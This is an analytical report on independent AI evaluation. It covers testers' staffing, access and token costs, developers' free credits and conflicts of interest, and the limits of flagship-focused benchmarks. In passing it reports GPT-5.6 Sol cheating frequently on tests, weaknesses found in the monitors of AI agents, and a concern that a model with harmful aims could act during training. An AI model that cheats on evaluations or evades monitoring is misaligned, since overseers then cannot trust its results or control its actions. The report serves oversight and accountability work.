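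The staff shortage also limits which questions METR can study. According to 金融界, METR researcher Neev Parikh says it restricts work on how models reason internally. He would like the whole field to have ten times as many people.

Barnes was asking for donations in her post and wants to attract applicants, so she had something to gain from both statements. But a group that wants donations has little reason to say it can already raise enough, which makes the August statement more convincing. METR hired people in the spring, including researchers from leading PhD programmes, so the shortage is slowing its growth but not stopping it.

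*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a lack of qualified people as the main barrier to strict outside auditing of AI companies. A Massachusetts bill would require a compliance audit every year and an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months. If it applied to five developers, auditors would need to complete about 15 risk assessments a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", but she doesn't think the difficulty is insurmountable.

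Irwin's evidence mostly concerns people who can question a company and judge its safety measures. Running a standard benchmark takes more common skills, so a shortage of auditors needn't stop testers from covering more models with simple tests.

### Too little time before release

Testers who want results before a model is released also depend on when and how the developer gives them access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. METR can't fit its usual procedure into a few days, however much money it has.

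Testers also told Axios that they often shared a single API connection with other groups. The developer limited how much they could send through it, so they quickly reached the cap and couldn't run large evaluations before release.

A cap on tokens per minute can add days to an evaluation. A thousand runs like the 50-step example would process about 5.2 billion tokens, so finishing them in a day would require 3.6 million tokens per minute. With a cap at a tenth of that rate, the runs would take ten days, or 20 if two testers each did the full set and shared the connection equally. Real evaluations would finish sooner because they usually include many shorter tasks. For an unreleased model, only the developer can raise the cap.

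Testing earlier gives evaluators more time, but the model may be unfinished. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and had written down its observations by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before it published them.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks testing just before public release comes too late, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or while the developer is testing it. Testing during training would make outside groups even more dependent on developers, since they would need access to models that are still changing.

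### How far does goodwill explain the problem?

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says that companies give testers access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He told Axios that short testing periods, limited API access and expensive benchmarks all seem to follow from this.

His argument works better for time and API access than for the cost of benchmarks, because the developer controls both time and access. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws.

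Canal said his company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market to build the test responsibly. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other buyers. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before EquiStamp tested any model. Better relations with AI developers wouldn't lower the market price, although a developer could offer to pay it.

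One AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new flaws by searching the open internet. That might save money, but a tester would be relying on the ability it wanted to measure, and the model could find flaws in other people's systems.

Developers can also control what testers publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it made no changes it considered problematic, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

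Anthropic used similar powers more heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors, which is plausible, but readers still can't check much of the report's reasoning.

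These restrictions affect the depth and openness of a test more than the number of models tested. They can also affect which developers a tester covers, since models from a company that refuses early access can be tested only after release. But developers' willingness to grant access can't explain why METR skipped flagship models that anyone could pay to use.

### Downloadable models need a suitable host

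Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones need expensive hardware to run, so testers often rent access from a hosting company.

METR needs a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data. Otherwise, the model could score below its real ability, or METR's private tasks could leak into training data and future models could learn the answers.

Finding and checking such a host takes staff time, so a low token price doesn't make an open-weight model easy for METR to test. A university group that uses public tasks can choose from more hosts, since it has less to lose if a host keeps its data. It can also run a smaller model on its own machines.

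### Where the bill itself is the barrier

For many university groups, the cost of tokens may be a tighter limit than staff time. A group might have students ready to run a benchmark but no grant to cover the $9,500 that Hugging Face estimates for testing one agent on PaperBench.

Some tests cost this group money even when the model is free. Testers use The Well, a collection of physics simulations, to measure how well a type of neural network learns to predict physical systems. Testing one new design requires training it 80 times, for 12 hours each time. Hugging Face estimates that this costs about $2,400 in rented hardware, and a tester can't avoid that cost by choosing a model with cheaper tokens.

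Universities have trouble keeping staff too. Hugging Face cites research showing that about 70% of people completing AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Most of those who stay are paid far less than METR's top salaries, so tokens probably make up a larger share of the cost of each test than at METR.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows that a university group can be limited by more than money. Repeated runs would have multiplied its bill, and its team also had to deal with leaked test data and faulty environments, which buying more tokens couldn't have fixed.

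### What another $100,000 would change

An extra $100,000 for tokens would pay for about 14 flagship evaluations at METR, at $7,000 each. These would take one team 28 weeks at two weeks per model, so METR would probably have to give up other work to use the money. The case that staff limit METR is fairly strong, because its procedure, its skipped models and Barnes's statements all support it. Most of this evidence comes from METR itself, though, and it doesn't show how much a shortage of people, rather than unsuitable tasks, weakens each evaluation.

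A university group with a working benchmark could use $100,000 much faster. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $4,400 per model, that would cover 22 more models with one attempt at each task. At these prices, money is very likely the first limit for small academic groups that want to test flagship models as agents. It is much less clear how many groups have dropped a flagship for this reason.

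More money might not help anyone testing an unreleased model through a capped connection, because time and access are the main limits there. Axios based its report of this problem partly on unnamed testers and did not say how many had it. These limits should ease once the model is on sale, when testers can buy their own access and take as long as they need.

The role of money is hardest to judge for government institutes. Token costs are unlikely to limit testing at the UK AI Security Institute, which already pays for long runs, but they may limit smaller institutes in other countries.

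## Who pays for independent testing, and do free credits from developers steer it?

Donors pay for most of the work at METR and Epoch AI, and British taxpayers pay for the UK AI Security Institute. AI developers also contribute, mainly by letting testers use their models for free. A tester can spend a developer's free tokens only on that developer's models, which makes those models cheaper to test than a competitor's. This could influence which models testers choose, especially at small groups, but there is little sign of it in METR's record.

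### METR

METR's income comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, which is itself an independent tester. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies.

METR's income has grown quickly. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant of about $38 million for METR and the research institution RAND, of which METR's share was about $17 million. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each of three areas of work in 2026, or $15 million in all. It raised nearly five times that amount, roughly $71 million in commitments, in the six months to August 2026. Donors may pay this out over several years, and METR's *Updates* lists many uses for it, including risk assessments and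 investigations of AI incidents. Still, at $7,000 each, $71 million would buy the tokens for about 10,000 flagship evaluations.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that several companies let METR use their models for research even when it isn't running a particular evaluation.

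In an August security notice, METR (2026) reported that intruders had used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given it for free, which gives some idea of how large this support can be. METR was slow to notice partly because it wasn't paying for the tokens, so "there was no natural token spend ceiling". It also had no way then to cap spending on that kind of account, but has since added spending alerts where it can.

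The $600,000 shows how generous the arrangement was, though it doesn't measure METR's own use, which could be much higher or lower. In three weeks, one free account supplied enough tokens for about 85 flagship evaluations at $7,000 each. A university group paying for its own tokens would have run out of money long before using that many.

Developers also give METR access that it can't buy, so it would still depend on them if it paid for every token. METR (2026) reports that it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic gave it API access for 10 business days with the model's reasoning visible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and office space in October 2026.

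### Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. It has given nearly $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. Its donations make up about 96% of the total value of listed donations with stated amounts.

Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026. If Epoch AI spent all of the money on testing, it could run the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on Claude Fable 5.2 about 36 times, or make 16 passes through GPQA Diamond on each of more than 450 models at flagship prices. A cash grant is more useful than free credits of the same value because Epoch AI can spend it on any developer's models.

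Developers are also among Epoch AI's clients. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and in 2026 it tested a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath. It has worked for OpenAI on FrontierMath several times, and for Anthropic on a small pilot for a new benchmark. The list doesn't include the amounts they paid. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit back into its mission, mainly public research.

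Developers' fees therefore help pay for research on developers' models. They are probably a small part of the total, since Epoch AI says it funds its benchmarking mainly through grants and donations. But without knowing how much each developer pays, outsiders can't tell how much Epoch AI would lose if one of these clients left.

### Governments and universities

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million from the British government. With that much money, it has little financial need for free credits. British public money also reaches other testers. The institute has supported METR, and its parent department hired Epoch AI as a consultant in 2024 and 2025.

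University groups have much less money, and some get free credits from developers. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after a year. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, $1,000 pays for about 540 runs, less than a quarter of the roughly 2,400 that the leaderboard used per model.

The same $1,000 pays for many exam-style tests of small models. But a student who wants to compare OpenAI's models with Google's or DeepSeek's still has to find money to test the other companies' models.

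### How free credits could change the choice

Suppose a university group wants to test eight flagship models, each of which costs $7,000 in tokens. The developers of four of them offer enough free credits to cover the whole test. The other four developers offer nothing. If the group has plenty of staff time, its own money is the only limit:

| Group's own money | Models tested without credits | Models tested with credits | Share with free credits |
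|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| $14,000 | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| $28,000 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

When a testing group has little money, credits skew its selection toward the developers that give them, but they don't have to reduce coverage of other developers. Without credits, a group with $14,000 might test one model from a developer that offers them and one from a developer that doesn't. With credits, it can test all four free models and spend its money on two of the others. It then tests twice as many models from developers that gave nothing, although their share of the results falls from a half to a third.

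Credits can do more harm when the group is short of staff. Suppose it has $28,000 but time to test only four models. Without credits, it might test two models from the developers that now offer them and two from other developers. With credits, it could test the same mix for $14,000, or test four free models and keep all $28,000 for wages. The other developers' models each cost $7,000 more and take just as long to test, so a group that badly needs the money might drop them altogether.

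Free tokens can also affect how thoroughly a tester examines each model. When someone else is paying, a tester can easily add repeats, try another scaffold or raise the token budget. AISI found in its cyber tests that a larger budget can lengthen a model's time horizon sevenfold. If a tester gave the larger budget only to models it could run for free, those models would look much more capable than their rivals.

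A higher score on a coding test helps a developer sell its model, but a higher score on a test of hacking ability could lead to restrictions on the model. Free tokens can therefore bias a measurement without favouring the company that gave them.

### Does METR's coverage follow the free tokens?

METR added roughly 22 models to its time-horizon log between March 2025 and May 2026, and 16 of them came from the five developers it names as giving tokens. Their share rose from nine of at least 15 models in 2025 to all seven in 2026.

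OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made all 16 models. One would expect this if free tokens steered METR's choices, but also if METR chose the strongest models, because these three companies make most of the leading flagships.

Several cases count against the idea that METR tests whatever models it can use for free. Meta and Amazon gave METR tokens, but neither has a model in the log. METR skipped Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, although both developers give it tokens. In 2025 it tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI, none of which it lists as giving tokens.

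Cost seems unlikely to explain why METR left out Grok 4.3, the best example for the view that free credits steer testing. xAI isn't on METR's list of token providers, and METR added none of xAI's models after Grok 4. But even at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the tokens for a full evaluation would cost about $7,000, or one ten-thousandth of what METR raised in six months. A shortage of staff, or less interest in xAI's models, seems more likely.

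METR's closer work with companies looks more concentrated. Its risk-report reviews, tests of internal monitoring and pre-release evaluations from January to early November 2026 all concerned Anthropic or OpenAI, which both give it free tokens. But most of this work requires confidential documents or access to internal systems, so neither free tokens nor a large cash budget would have given METR access to xAI's monitoring systems, for example.

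A better test would compare METR's coverage of each developer before and after the free tokens started, but METR's list includes neither dates nor amounts. So there is no good evidence that free tokens determine which models METR tests, though 22 models are too few to rule out a modest effect. Free tokens ought to affect small university groups more, because $7,000 matters far more to them, but nobody seems to have checked.

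### The fear of losing goodwill

Free tokens could influence what a tester writes even if they don't affect which models it tests. A developer that dislikes a report can stop providing the tokens, and a tester that knows this may word its reports more carefully.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the main product those companies sell. He grants that taking tokens worth millions of dollars may be ethically reasonable, but he doesn't think METR can call itself independent while it does so.

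He is right that free tokens are worth money, since METR would otherwise have to buy them. But they are less useful than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them, and salaries are probably its larger expense. Barnes had already named free model access as one of METR's conflicting incentives, so METR doesn't deny the problem.

METR has also published findings that are unflattering to its token providers. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently, and its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The criticism evidently didn't end METR's relationship with Anthropic, which let METR's staff into its offices seven months after the Anthropic findings came out in March 2026.

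That is only partly reassuring, because published criticism can't show what a tester chose to leave out, and the companies sometimes see the text first. For example, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, although METR approved the final version.

### Known accounts

To give a tester free credits, a developer has to know which account belongs to the tester. It could then serve that account a better version of the model than ordinary customers get, or run the model at a higher effort setting.

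Artificial Analysis guards against this by running some of its tests through anonymous accounts. Such checks can be cheap. One anonymous pass through GPQA Diamond would cost about $80 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, assuming 10,000 output tokens per answer. If answers varied as much as in the earlier GPT-5 example, comparing that pass with 16 passes on the known account would be enough to detect a gap of about four percentage points. Detecting smaller gaps would take more passes.

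Anonymous checks don't work for unreleased models, because only invited testers can use those models. They would also be awkward for METR on some public models, because its accounts can have special arrangements, such as a promise from the developer not to keep METR's data. A developer can't apply those arrangements to a customer it doesn't recognise.

### Results that others can't afford to repeat

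In posts on X that TechCrunch quoted in April 2025, Ross Taylor, head of the AI company General Reasoning, wrote that AI companies were starting to report benchmark results that took far more computing than academics could pay for. He said nobody else would be able to reproduce them, and wondered whether such results still counted as science.

Taylor was writing about developers' own results, but free tokens can create the same problem for independent testers. Repeating one of METR's flagship evaluations might require $7,000 or more in tokens, which another well-funded institute could afford but most students could not. With fewer people able to repeat a test that relies on free tokens, a mistake in it could go unnoticed for longer.

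Epoch AI publishes the model's answers, scores and token counts for most of the benchmarks it runs itself, so readers can find grading errors without buying any tokens. They can't tell from these records whether the model would get the same score again. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes runs only for 10 public questions, so that the others don't leak into training data.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

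The best-known dispute about a developer funding an independent tester was over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch AI didn't make this public until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had achieved a record score on it. Kyle Wiggers reported in TechCrunch in January 2025 that some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

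OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set to check OpenAI's results. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, but admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians.

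OpenAI's money affected which test existed more than which models Epoch AI tested, and it gave OpenAI access to questions that its competitors couldn't see. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, outsiders had good reason to be suspicious of the o3 score once they learned about the arrangement. An earlier announcement would have let them take the arrangement into account from the start.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 on a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. The model scored about 10%, compared with the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had probably used more computing, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But Epoch AI did publish the much lower score, which suggests that OpenAI's funding didn't stop it from reporting unfavorable results.

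Epoch AI now promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its client list includes OpenAI, for the development of FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025 and for two more FrontierMath projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

Testers have different rules about developers' money. METR refuses donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct others to make. Its earlier position allowed gifts from employees as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding.

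Transluce, another non-profit tester, accepts such gifts. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. The policy also allows paid evaluations, although Transluce had done none by November 2026. Transluce may also accept free computing credits, and says it will disclose them in any publication that relied on them.

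METR's rule removes more of the conflict of interest, but Transluce's gives readers more information about what remains. Readers can see that more than a third of Transluce's money came from people at two companies whose models it might test, while METR says only that the free tokens it receives are significant. Publishing the dollar value of each developer's support every year would let readers judge the conflict.

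METR also has a general test for conflicts of interest, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Under this test, staff should write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many outsiders would trust it less, and asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for checks on oil companies.

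The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a common standard, AEF-1, that requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest and not to be under the developer's control. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in it. For example, its checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer, but not about recent jobs or job offers. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, and the answer to that question was still "No", although METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

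Another gap matters more for free credits. AEF-1 says the company under test must not control the tester, but it doesn't expressly say the same about that company's competitors. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to any company whose product competes with one under discussion can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

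Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in the company in 2025, and OpenAI chose it in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's systems from the inside. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but if Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

The same reasoning applies to tokens. Free credits from OpenAI are a possible conflict of interest when a tester evaluates OpenAI's models, and also when it evaluates models from xAI or DeepSeek. METR gets tokens from five competing companies, which is better than relying on one, but that balance doesn't help developers outside the five. Transluce addresses this problem in its policy by promising to disclose money from a developer's immediate competitors as well as from the developer.

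Rules about employees and companies also don't cover the donors' own investments. Gyges says that Coefficient Giving's main funders invest in Anthropic, which matters most for Epoch AI, since nearly all of its large donations come from Coefficient Giving. He adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. He suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but says he can't prove it.

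Coefficient Giving's grants don't obviously push Epoch AI to flatter Anthropic, even if an investor in Anthropic might prefer that, because Epoch AI can spend them on testing any developer's models and insists on full editorial independence over what it publishes. Epoch AI has a more direct interest of its own, because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks so that it will have more money if AI becomes very important. Transluce bars itself from owning shares in AI developers.

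Personal ties are harder to regulate. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testers too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI, for instance, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. People in the field told Curi that it has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to testing models.

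### Would payment be better than free tokens?

Not everyone thinks testers should refuse developers' money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in larger and older industries, and combines this with a conflict-of-interest policy.

More than 100 people signed an open letter in September 2026 that would allow payment under certain conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that testers working inside AI companies must not accept payment or rewards that depend on their findings, and that they shouldn't have other significant business with the leading AI companies. Neither condition rules out free tokens that don't depend on the results. The second condition could be a problem for a tester that also sells benchmarks or consulting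 to developers.

A fee makes a tester's relationship with a developer easier to see because it comes with a contract and a price. But a tester that depends on fees needs its clients to come back, whereas METR could survive without its free tokens. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting a separate body in charge of funding and accrediting testers.

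METR could also remove part of the conflict by paying for its tests of public models. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the tokens for all of the roughly 22 models in its log would have cost about $154,000 with caching, or about $1 million without it. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of the $71 million. The true cost would be higher, because METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and some of its evaluations need restarts. But it could start by paying only for the evaluations, and readers would no longer have to wonder whether it chose the models in its log because they were free to test.

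## What is missed when testers concentrate on flagship models?

A developer's smaller models are usually no more capable than its flagship, so testing the flagship first is a sensible use of scarce staff time. But the flagship's results indicate an upper limit only on ability, and that limit goes out of date as newer small models appear. Concentrating on flagships also leaves gaps in comparisons between developers and produces trends that describe the leading models better than typical ones.

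### When one test can stand for several

Suppose a developer sells three models, and the flagship can do everything the two smaller ones can. If the flagship fails every task in a test of dangerous abilities, the smaller models will fail too. A tester that needs two weeks of staff time per model then saves four weeks by testing only the flagship.

The assumption holds fairly well for models released at about the same time. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 mini about 142 and GPT-5 nano about 139. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, also placed o4-mini just below o3 and GPT-4o-mini below GPT-4o.

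Small models soon overtake older flagships. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, o4-mini scored 2.47 and the older flagship o1 scored 2.28, a difference equal to about four months of progress by the best models. GPT-6.2 Sol likewise matched GPT-6 Astra within about ten weeks. A tester that relies on flagships to set an upper limit on what smaller models can do therefore has to keep testing new flagships.

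The limit is also useful only while flagships fail. If a flagship passes a test of dangerous abilities, testers have to test its smaller relatives to find out whether they pass too. This problem is growing as flagships improve. METR's test of Mythos 5, for example, didn't produce an upper bound.

### Safeguards and downloadable weights

A weaker model can be easier to misuse. Suppose a flagship can complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks but refuses 99% of requests for them, while a smaller model can complete only 20% but refuses half of the requests. Someone who asked once for each task would succeed on 0.6% of them with the flagship and 10% with the smaller model. A test of ability alone would make the flagship look more dangerous.

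Safeguards are weakest on models that anyone can download. The developer can't withdraw the copies, and users can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

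According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a summary of one researcher's work, GLM 5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index but trails the best closed models by six to seven months. A tester that followed only the leading closed models would have skipped it. Tests of those models probably gave fair warning that GLM 5.3's level of cyber ability was coming, but they couldn't show when it would arrive in a model whose developer can't monitor users or cut them off.

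### Cheap models with many attempts or more help

Several runs of a cheap model can match one run of an expensive one. If a model has a probability p of completing a task in one run, the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of succeeding at a task on each run has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 runs and a 90% chance in 45. Claude Haiku 5.5's basic token prices are one-eightieth of Claude Fable 5.2's. If every run used the same number of tokens and the prompts stayed short, 45 runs on Haiku 5.5 would cost about 56% as much as one run on Fable 5.2.

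Running a cheap model several times works only if someone can recognise the successful run and the model has some chance of success. GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of METR's tasks near its limit, so a few more attempts would probably not have helped on those.

Expert help can also narrow the gap. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described software flaws the model had found. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the security company AISLE tested small, cheap open-weight models on the same flaws, and they recovered much of the same analysis. All eight models detected the first flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, according to *Small models also found the vulnerabilities*.

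The small models had an easier job than Mythos because AISLE had already isolated the relevant code for them. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* adds that the small models received hints about what to look for, and that only one of the eight fully recovered the second flaw.

AISLE argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that a second study, by Vidoc, reached a similar conclusion. A security company has a commercial reason to favor that conclusion, and AISLE's test shows only that small models can do part of the work once someone has narrowed the search, not that they could have found the flaws alone. A test that gives a flagship and a small model the same simple scaffold could miss that ability.

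### Comparing developers

Developers have different strengths, so one developer's model can be better at some tasks than another developer's flagship. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

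Flagship scores can also be a poor guide for someone choosing a cheap model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores far higher than Meta's Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index, but the companies' cheap models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember, have the same score. A buyer who knew only the flagship scores would probably expect Anthropic's cheap model to be better.

When independent results are missing, readers have to rely on the developer's own, which may be cherry-picked. Epoch AI's tests and outside leaderboards reduce this bias. But Epoch AI said in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritised leading models, "so coverage for smaller models is spottier". The protection against cherry-picking is therefore probably weakest for small models.

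Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tailor them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

Academic papers tend to miss the leading models instead. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, found that the models tested in them were typically about 94 points behind the frontier on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. At that gap, people would prefer the leading model's answer about 63% of the time.

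### How the Epoch index handles missing scores

Most models on the index have been tested on only a few of its benchmarks. In late 2025, Epoch AI said it used 1,103 scores for 126 models and 37 benchmarks. That is about 24% of the 4,662 scores that testing every model on every benchmark would have produced.

A full table for the current 264 models and 59 benchmarks would hold 15,576 scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* doesn't give the number of scores in use, but each model needs at least four, so the table must be at least 7% full. If models still average just under nine scores each, as they did in late 2025, it is about 15% full. Matching the old density would take about 3,700 scores, or 14 per model, so the table has probably become emptier as it has grown.

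A missing score doesn't count as a failure. The index estimates each model's ability, along with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, from the scores that exist. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as:

> 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability. Two of the benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ability of 150 should therefore score about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

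A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI and another that scores 59% on WeirdML would both have an estimated ability of about 150, even if neither had been tested on both benchmarks. Their scores can be compared because other models have been tested on both.

The method works well despite some kinds of gaps in the data. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly removed benchmarks at random, the estimated rate of progress stayed close to the original. *Messier* (2026), which pooled agent results from a different mix of benchmarks, ranked 74 models in a similar order to Epoch AI's index, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This supports the broad order but is weaker evidence for the order of models with nearly equal scores.

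### When the index can mislead

Real gaps in benchmark results aren't random, because testers choose which models to run on which benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. If testers had run it in only one of these areas, its general score would have been close to its score in that area. The leading score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, so the six-point difference equals about five months of progress.

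Epoch AI's entry rule may lead testers to give flagships and small models different tests. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for guessing and known errors. Cheap question-and-answer tests are often enough for a small model, but a flagship that scores above 90% on them needs harder tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says these take more time and money to create. If fewer models take both kinds of test, the link between the two kinds becomes less certain. Ho and colleagues found more outliers when they required less overlap.

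Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found that old benchmarks can mislead too when it rebuilt the index with four separate skills. Its table of scores was only 6% full, partly because it treated each effort setting as a separate model. Repeated calculations gave different answers until the project added assumptions, including that new releases usually improve on earlier models in the same family. The resulting index put humans ahead of current models on old question-and-answer tests, but nobody had run the eight tests that best define this skill on a current leading model.

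The formula can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI counts perfect scores as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that implies an ability 11 points higher than a score of 99% would. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Readers should check the uncertainty ranges before treating a small lead as real. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% range was about five points wide for o1-mini and just under three for the larger o1. But a range based on a model's existing scores can't fully account for skills nobody has tested.

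### What a trend in flagship scores describes

Epoch AI calculates its 14-point annual trend from models that set a record when they came out. METR's time-horizon chart also tracks models at or near the frontier. A typical model on sale is weaker than the models in either analysis.

Concentrating on flagship models affects the level of a trend more than its slope. Suppose the best model's time horizon rises from one hour to four to 16 over two years, and typical models always follow a year later. A typical model's horizon is always a quarter as long, but it grows at the same rate. The slopes would differ only if the lag changed.

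Choosing record-holders also favours lucky results. If five models all had a true score of 160 and each estimate had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest estimate would average about 161.7. This bias would change the slope only if more models began competing for the record or the estimates became more or less precise.

Some critics argue that METR's method almost guarantees steady growth because METR adds models that seem likely to advance the frontier and tests them on the kinds of task that developers are already training models to do. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, similarly argues that existing models heavily influence the design of benchmarks, which can distort trends in both the Epoch index and METR's chart.

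The chart leaves out typical models, as its critics say. Adding only models likely to set records makes the line rise, but it doesn't determine how fast. Nguyen and Fithian, who recalculated the horizons of 26 models, note that the calculation doesn't use release dates, and they don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

They do find that equal ratios on the chart can represent very different amounts of progress. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. A weak model with a four-minute horizon may therefore be closer in ability to one with a 15-minute horizon than a reader would expect from the numbers.

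METR describes its page as a set of measurements of public frontier models and tells readers not to treat it as "a complete record of the most capable models". Others read more into it, and Nguyen and Fithian cite comparisons with Moore's law and the Keeling Curve, the long-running record of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

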